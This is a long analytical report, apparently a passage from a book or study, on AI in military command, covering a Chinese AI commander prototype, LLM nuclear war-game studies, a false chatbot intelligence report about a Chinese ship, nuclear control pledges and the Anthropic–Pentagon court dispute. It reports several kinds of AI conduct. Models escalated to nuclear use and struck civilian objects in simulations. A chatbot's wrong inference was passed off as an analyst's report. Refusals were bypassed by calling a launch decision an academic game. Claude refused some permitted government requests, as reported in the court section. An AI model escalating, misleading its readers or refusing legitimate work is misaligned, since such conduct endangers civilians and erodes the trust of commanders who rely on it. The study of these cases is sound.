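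The program imitates how an experienced officer decides under pressure. When it identifies a new threat, it searches its memory for a similar situation and adapts what worked then. It settles for a satisfactory plan instead of calculating the best one, and it learns from victories and defeats. According to Casawi's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a longer version of the newspaper's report, the researchers capped the program's memory so that it forgets as people do, and they can adjust its personality. The default personality is that of a calm, seasoned strategist.

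The team wanted to do without people because a program can run many more simulations than a general has time for. If a plan fails in 5 per cent of possible battles, a general who runs three simulations has a 14 per cent chance of seeing it fail at least once. A hundred automatic runs raise that chance to more than 99 per cent. But the program must be able to make the mistakes a real commander would make, and find the same remedies. If its memory contains no case of a blockade that lasts for months, all hundred runs may omit that possibility.

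Chen connects the program's confinement to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which a machine may not lead troops. *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), the paper behind the report, presents the program as a missing part for simulations without people. It therefore had no role outside the laboratory, which is another explanation for its confinement. The paper's abstract describes a framework and several models but no test results. The report's more dramatic details warrant caution because Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) accused the same newspaper of completely misrepresenting an earlier paper from the same journal.

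Other Chinese researchers were doubtful about machines at this level. In *Application Mode Research on Hybrid Intelligence Wargame*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) judged that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, could play an enemy in tactical training but could not cope with the complexity of campaign decisions, and they proposed combining it with human judgement. Jia's team used a different method, so the two papers do not contradict each other, but campaign command was clearly still unsolved.

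The project's designers call the highest commander the "sole core decision-making entity" of an operation, with ultimate responsibility. The published accounts describe no simulated commissar or Party committee. If the model leaves them out, it will decide faster than a real headquarters that has to consult them.

The ban on giving AI real command has two justifications. Chen gives a political one, that authority over troops belongs to the Party. PLA Daily mostly argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war, and Lim found that operational arguments outnumbered those about Party control by more than 20 to one. The argument from human responsibility may appeal to officers partly because it would protect an experienced general from a politician's software as well as from a rogue machine.

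China is no longer the only country to test AI in a command role. The US Army's staff college has used language models as a virtual higher headquarters in a large exercise, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026).

### Orders, prototypes and fielded systems

The PLA's requests to suppliers are the best evidence of what it wants from AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and closely read those that concerned command, intelligence and targeting. Some were for software to predict unrest and political crises from news and social media. One was meant to help operational commanders plan responses to major events, and another was for control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Some were for language models, including DeepSeek's.

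Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request led to a working system that units adopted. They think decision support matters especially to the PLA because its leaders do not trust their officers' decisions.

Research papers show a similar mixture of ambition and small trials. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, describe a language-model system for command. They report advantages in understanding military terms and handling several kinds of input, and extended the system to directing crewed and uncrewed platforms. *Exploring the Application of Large Language Models in Military Information Services* (2025) has the more modest aim of helping soldiers who struggle to write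 official reports, using a small model from Tsinghua University and a dataset of just over 500 news items.

Software may also be used to evaluate commanders. In *Operational Command Behaviors Evaluation Based on Characteristics of Combat Operations*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a program to grade human joint commanders from the sequence of events their orders caused in a war game. For a leadership worried about its officers' ability, such a program could be useful much sooner than an AI commander.

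None of this shows that the PLA has fielded an AI system that directs campaigns. The public record consists mainly of doctrine, purchase requests and laboratory work, though classified programmes may be further along. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles and found that many PLA decision-makers now recognise that integrating AI will be hard and could create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

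### Will AI strengthen the centre or force it to delegate?

One prediction is that AI suits centralised command because it lets the centre see and direct every unit. The PLA has a motive to use AI this way. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that the demand for loyalty to the Party permeates the PLA's culture, and Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises the possibility of using AI to bypass disloyal officers. The request for control of 80 aircraft and Sun's central model base both fit the prediction.

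The opposite prediction is that AI will force the centre to delegate, because communication links fail and machines act faster than headquarters can approve. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two Chinese scholars of international relations, argued that AI makes individual units more capable and pushes the campaign and tactical levels towards decentralised networks, which are more flexible and harder to destroy. Sun likewise expects small, scattered units to sense and decide more for themselves. Chen reports that forward drones and robotic dogs are getting more freedom to move and fire while people keep command at headquarters.

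If each of the 80 aircraft needs a new instruction every two minutes, one officer at the centre has 1.5 seconds for each. The officer is the bottleneck, since a radio signal covers 200 miles in about a thousandth of a second. A program could take over, but then software at the centre would direct the aircraft instead of a person. Real authority would pass from pilots and squadron leaders to the software and whoever sets its priorities.

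Even that program has to reach the aircraft. The table assumes that each link works or fails independently of the others.

| Chance that each link works | Average number of aircraft out of contact | Chance that all 80 are in contact |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 95% | 4 | 2% |
| 90% | 8 | 0.02% |

Jamming would probably cut many links at once, which is worse for the commander than links failing a few at a time. The centre therefore has to delegate by giving the aircraft instructions for when they lose contact. Delegating to a machine with preset limits rather than to a lieutenant may suit a leadership that fears disloyalty, so AI could weaken junior officers whichever prediction comes true. Given the arithmetic, some delegation to machines is very likely in a war against a capable enemy, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that Chinese officers would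 gain any freedom.

Central direction is also weaker when the centre is misinformed. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear, and that their false reports will feed into AI planning tools. If 60 per cent of units are ready for war, and all of the ready units and 90 per cent of the unready ones report that they are, a report of readiness is true 62.5 per cent of the time. That is barely better than the 60 per cent chance one would assume without a report. Better software can't correct this without other information, such as fuel consumption or satellite pictures. Systems that rely on sensors, including most targeting software, are much less affected.

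The leadership knows about the false reports. The commission warned against "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary rules from late 2025. PLA Daily published 77 articles discussing flawed training data in 2025, up from nine in 2018. Yet Lim found no article linking the fear that purges create to the data that military AI would use. He grants that writers may see the link but be unable to publish it. The effect on planning software is still a prediction, since nobody outside the PLA has compared its reports with its real readiness.

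### The same pull in the West, and China's view of America

Western forces face similar pressure to centralise command, as Maven's shared display and the general who chose a bomb from a video feed suggest. Simonetti and Tripodi warn that centralisation may also bypass the staff whose job is to advise. The two armies differ mainly in how officers can resist it. An American colonel whose superior takes over a patrol can appeal to doctrine, and Matei and Reed even treat the gap between what a superior and a subordinate know as a pillar of mission command. A Chinese colonel has the emergency exception but must answer to a committee. In practice the two armies may differ less, because American commanders also ignore their doctrine.

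Chinese writers study American military AI closely and find things to admire as well as criticise. Jia's team described the US Army's AI as merely a commander's "virtual staff". Sun admires an American experiment in forecasting ammunition needs, in which machine learning was right 74 per cent of the time and the existing system 25 per cent.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) is more critical, arguing that a human in the loop is a formality unless that person has adequate information, enough time, a genuine veto and records that others can trace. It describes the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as too abstract for software that ranks targets and drafts plans, and calls for rules on which tasks require logs and which recommendations must show their sources and confidence. It declines to blame the Minab strike on an AI system without evidence that one caused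 it.

Lim makes much the same complaint about China, that humans can keep formal authority after the conditions that make it real are gone. The problem is easier to document in the American case because the Fudan essay could draw on Senate hearings, Pentagon directives and press reports of contracts, whereas Probasco and colleagues had to work from purchase notices that are no longer online.

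## Decisions on war and nuclear use: simulations, a false report and state pledges

Governments reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans more firmly than any other military decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will remain in control of it. But leaders deciding on war have to rely on other people's reports of what the enemy is doing and advice on how to respond, and AI now helps to write both. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

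### War games played by language models

The best-known early tests of language models in crises date from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and unpredictable. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies.

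Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two did not have to match.

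Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a harsher one to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the affected side knew this had happened.

Each model led a country 14 times, because it played each rival six times and played both sides in one game against itself. The counts in the table are calculated from Payne's percentages. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

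| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

The simulation's accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by raising the model's chosen actions to the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn.

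GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. In games with no deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons one time in six and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them all eight times and won six. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it look like a restrained adviser.

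No model ever made a concession. Eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, but the mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position. Real crises sometimes end with a concession, as in 1962, when John F. Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. If an AI staff drafting a president's options behaved like these models, it might leave out such an offer, and somebody else would have to think of it. The design of the game probably explains some of this behavior, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, which left little to gain from compromise.

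*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets models choose during a conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 took part in 90 simulations set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the fighting went on, with the average civilian toll assigned by the simulation rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

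Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An office that buys a model may therefore make part of a strategic decision without knowing it. The result applies to unmodified commercial models, and a military version might behave better or worse.

### 380,000 answers about nuclear policy

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test in August 2026. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, with different countries as the decision-maker, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

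The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The average share for threats and use combined was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early in a war.

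GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's games, with very different results. One reason is that a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about a fifth of games of that length. GPT-5.2 did so in every game with a deadline, so the number of turns can't explain the whole gap. An opponent who keeps escalating and a deadline that brings defeat probably contributed too. A model's answer to a single question is therefore a poor guide to the advice it would give ten days into a crisis.

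The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model has a one-in-five chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a given crisis, and five headquarters each ask it once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. Its officers would not know whether the others had received something milder unless somebody compared the answers.

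The language of a question can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each made one decision, in different languages, after receiving the same history of a dispute over a fictional resource. Only one side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard in a headquarters, where officers play war games as part of their job.

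### From simulated choices to real advice

These studies can't predict what a government would do with AI. In them, a model makes the choice, whereas a staff would more likely use it to summarise reports or draft options for a person to choose from. Jensen and colleagues tested models without the documents, tools and instructions that a military system would have. They also have no human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether a nuclear share of 23 per cent is higher than experts would give.

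Fixed lists of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. A model that seems to reject an arms agreement may therefore do so only because the list has no option for cooperating on conditions.

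The evidence is stronger on reliability. A deadline, a change of language or a second attempt can alter what a model recommends, and any of these could occur in a real crisis without anyone noticing. Staffs could reduce the problem by putting each important question to the model several times, with the options in a different order each time, and showing the commander how much the answers vary. Jensen and colleagues recommend the same practices for testing models. Repetition won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, and Jensen and colleagues warn that stable answers are not automatically safe. In their test, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

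### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN published an account of an incident that had occurred that spring, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Later accounts of CNN's reporting, including Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, give the sequence of events:

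1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the military.
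5. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
6. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the error.

The operation did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false".

The analyst had no authority to order anyone to board a ship, and did not need it to influence the decision, because the report supplied the premise. If a Chinese ship really was carrying parts for a nuclear weapon into a war zone, intercepting it could seem reasonable, even urgent. A careful debate among officers about how to board the ship and how much force to use would not have revealed that the cargo was something else.

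The fourth step probably did the most damage. Readers have reason to doubt a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the same claim in a standard report looks like the conclusion of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The third step created a similar problem, because the chatbot made a single inference from two kinds of source, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for two sources independently confirming the cargo.

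James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argued in an essay for CSIS that the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement will blur in command. In the case of the ship, for example, identifying the cargo was a prediction and deciding whether to board was a judgement, but the prediction largely settled the decision. Johnson suggests that armed forces could try to keep the two apart through training and war games, though he expects time pressure, politics and automation bias to undermine this. Training would have helped with the ship only if it had taught officers to ask how the analyst knew what was on board.

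### How close it came to war

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and an earlier case is a reason for some caution about it. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case also shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese cargo before chatbots existed.

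The 2026 case was more dangerous in one respect. In 1993 the two governments had time to argue and arrange an inspection, but in 2026 armed Americans were preparing to board during a war in the region. A Chinese crew might have resisted, or a Chinese warship might have come to help. Either could have led to a serious confrontation, but nobody can say how likely a war was.

Defenders of human control can point out that people caught the mistake in time. This is reassuring if an official had to verify the sources before any boarding could begin, because then the safeguard worked, though late. But somebody may just have happened to feel uneasy, in which case the outcome was luck. Keating writes that CNN's account doesn't make clear how the error came to light.

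The whole account depends on anonymous sources, four of them according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The published accounts do not name the person who ordered the preparations or establish whether the defence secretary or the president knew about them. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is also unclear which checks the report passed and whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

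The conditions that produced the report are common. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 30 million and one prompt in a million led to a report as alarming and false as this one, there would be 30 such reports. According to Outlook India, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. Some also said that the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster.

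Chinese commentators drew a similar lesson. In the state-run Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who want China and the US to work together on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned that it is dangerous to put speed ahead of verification.

Before forces move on a report that AI helped to write, someone other than its author should check the central claim against the original material. That rule would have addressed this case. The checker would have compared the report with the intelligence on the manifest, and perhaps called the command in Hawaii that had supplied that intelligence. This might have taken an hour, which matters little when a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean. The rule works only if readers know that AI was involved, so the report's author would also have to mark which claims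 came from a program.

### Petrov's five missiles

Keating suggests that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack, and he correctly told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

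Petrov doubted the computers for several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed no missiles. The radar was a particularly valuable check because clouds could not cause false readings in the same way they could on a satellite.

Petrov's position in the chain of command was closer to the analyst's than to a president's. He could not order or forbid a launch, but leaders would have based their decision on his report, with only minutes to question it. Unlike the analyst at Special Operations Command, who passed a false warning on, Petrov stopped one near the bottom of the chain. He also knew that his warning came from a machine, while the officers who received the report about the ship apparently learned this about theirs only when they looked into it.

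A state could therefore replace Petrov with software and still truthfully claim that humans control its nuclear weapons, because the leader would still give the order. But the software would determine whether the leader received a warning, with nobody in between to watch the screen and judge, as Petrov did, that an attack with only five missiles made no sense.

One good decision doesn't prove that people generally judge warnings better than machines. Petrov later said that another officer on that shift would have raised the alarm. Software could also have prevented the crisis by recognising the reflection, and Soviet engineers later reduced the problem by cross-checking with a satellite in a different orbit. The case is good evidence for giving whoever assesses a warning a second source of information and the right to disbelieve the first, but weaker evidence for keeping every automatic tool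 out of the warning centre.

### What the pledges cover

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known pledge when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not define human control or provide any way to check compliance. It also does not mention the warnings, analysis and options that leaders would use to make the decision. The White House account also includes a much more general call for care in developing military AI.

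The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It specifically protects the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The policy therefore covers the transmission of an order as well as the decision itself. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for breaking it.

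The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" would cover Petrov's job. But the review was a policy document, so a later administration can replace it without approval from Congress.

The most recent pledge is the least certain. After Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*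 (2026). Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it requires less of the humans, since even an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is involved in the decision.

| Stage of a nuclear decision | What AI could do | Pledges that clearly cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Decide whether a signal is a missile | 2022 review |
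| Analysis | Explain what the enemy intends | 2022 review |
| Options | Draft and rank possible responses | 2022 review |
| Decision | Choose a response | Lima statement, 2022 review, Bessent's account |
| Transmission and launch | Verify the order and carry it out | 2025 act, 2022 review |

The boarding of the Chinese ship would not have broken the Lima statement, because it did not involve the use of a nuclear weapon. It would also have met the requirement Bessent described. A person asked the chatbot about the cargo, a person circulated the report, and people prepared the operation. The false premise still spread, because nobody examined it for most of that time.

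### Keeping control before the final order

A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After the military has detected and assessed a launch, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to respond before the missile lands. In that time, the president can ask a few questions but can't inspect satellite data. Much of the real authority over the decision therefore belongs to the people or systems that produced the warning and the list of options, even though the president keeps formal authority.

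The narrow pledge still has value, because states may have a motive to automate the final order as well. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. As David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), once leaders had activated the system, it would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the general staff. It would then pass the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The pledge would rule out removing such officers, who kept a person in control even though nearly everything they knew about the war would by then have come from the machinery.

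Banning AI from every earlier stage would be a mistake, since good software can catch a reflection or an inconsistent manifest that a tired officer would miss. A better rule would require independent confirmation, as with target lists. American early warning already does something similar by using both infrared satellites and ground radar to look for a launch. Using a single AI model to interpret both would weaken that protection.

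Such a rule would be hard to include in a treaty, because neither government could inspect the other's warning software without learning secrets that it might use in an attack. But each government has a strong reason to adopt the rule on its own, since a false warning could lead it into an unintended nuclear war whether or not its rival takes the same precautions.

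## Anthropic and the Pentagon: may a supplier limit what commanders do?

When governments promise human control of AI in war, they mean control by people in their own chain of command. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, a company outside that chain, disagreed over who may limit the military's use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

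### How the negotiations failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, later in Maven as well. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded the two disputed uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon saw no security risk in those terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

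That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

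On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

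### Limits on uses or a veto over operations

Anthropic argued that it was restricting certain kinds of use and leaving operations to the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

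His main reason for the limit on fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, though he wrote that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

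The first reason is compatible with a chain of command. A manufacturer that knows its missile fails in the cold should tell the commander, who might still choose to take the risk. The second reason is a political judgement about what a government should do with a tool that works. A company may refuse to sell on such grounds. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover.

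The government treats both limits as an intrusion into command. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Michael called the limits an "operational veto" in his memorandum justifying the designation. After the government won an early court victory in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "military authority and operational control" did not belong to a tech company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

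The government relied on two incidents. Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Later, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Nobody acted to stop that use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

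The telephone call is the better evidence for the government. A fixed ban on a kind of use applies to every operation, so planners can allow for it months ahead. An exception granted by telephone would let a company employee decide whether one operation could use Claude. Anthropic presumably meant the offer to make its limits more flexible, but it would have put the company into the chain of command.

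### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but they may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

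OpenAI's wording lets the government decide how strict this limit is. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. If department policy changes, OpenAI's limit changes with it, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to lift it. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

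### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
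| Must the motive be bad? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did Hegseth punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Winner | Anthropic | The government |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the first law is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. Lin found that Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government admitted that no law supported his ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

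In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted in the majority opinion that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

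PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refusals by Claude involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

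The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". It held that training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the second law as requiring malice too, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

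Her reading of the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, is more convincing. Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as defining it as "arrange, operate, or control" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Every software company arranges how its product works, so this definition covers nearly all of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk.

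The majority's practical concern was still reasonable, because a commander whose software stops in mid-battle suffers the same harm whatever the supplier intended. The Pentagon could address much of that concern by not buying Claude. In the California case, it replied that this would not stop subcontractors from building Claude into other products, but Lin thought ordinary procurement rules probably could.

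The two courts can both be right about their statutes, but they disagree about why Hegseth acted. The D.C. Circuit found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for what it said in public.

The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government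 rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's preliminary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### One order in a strait

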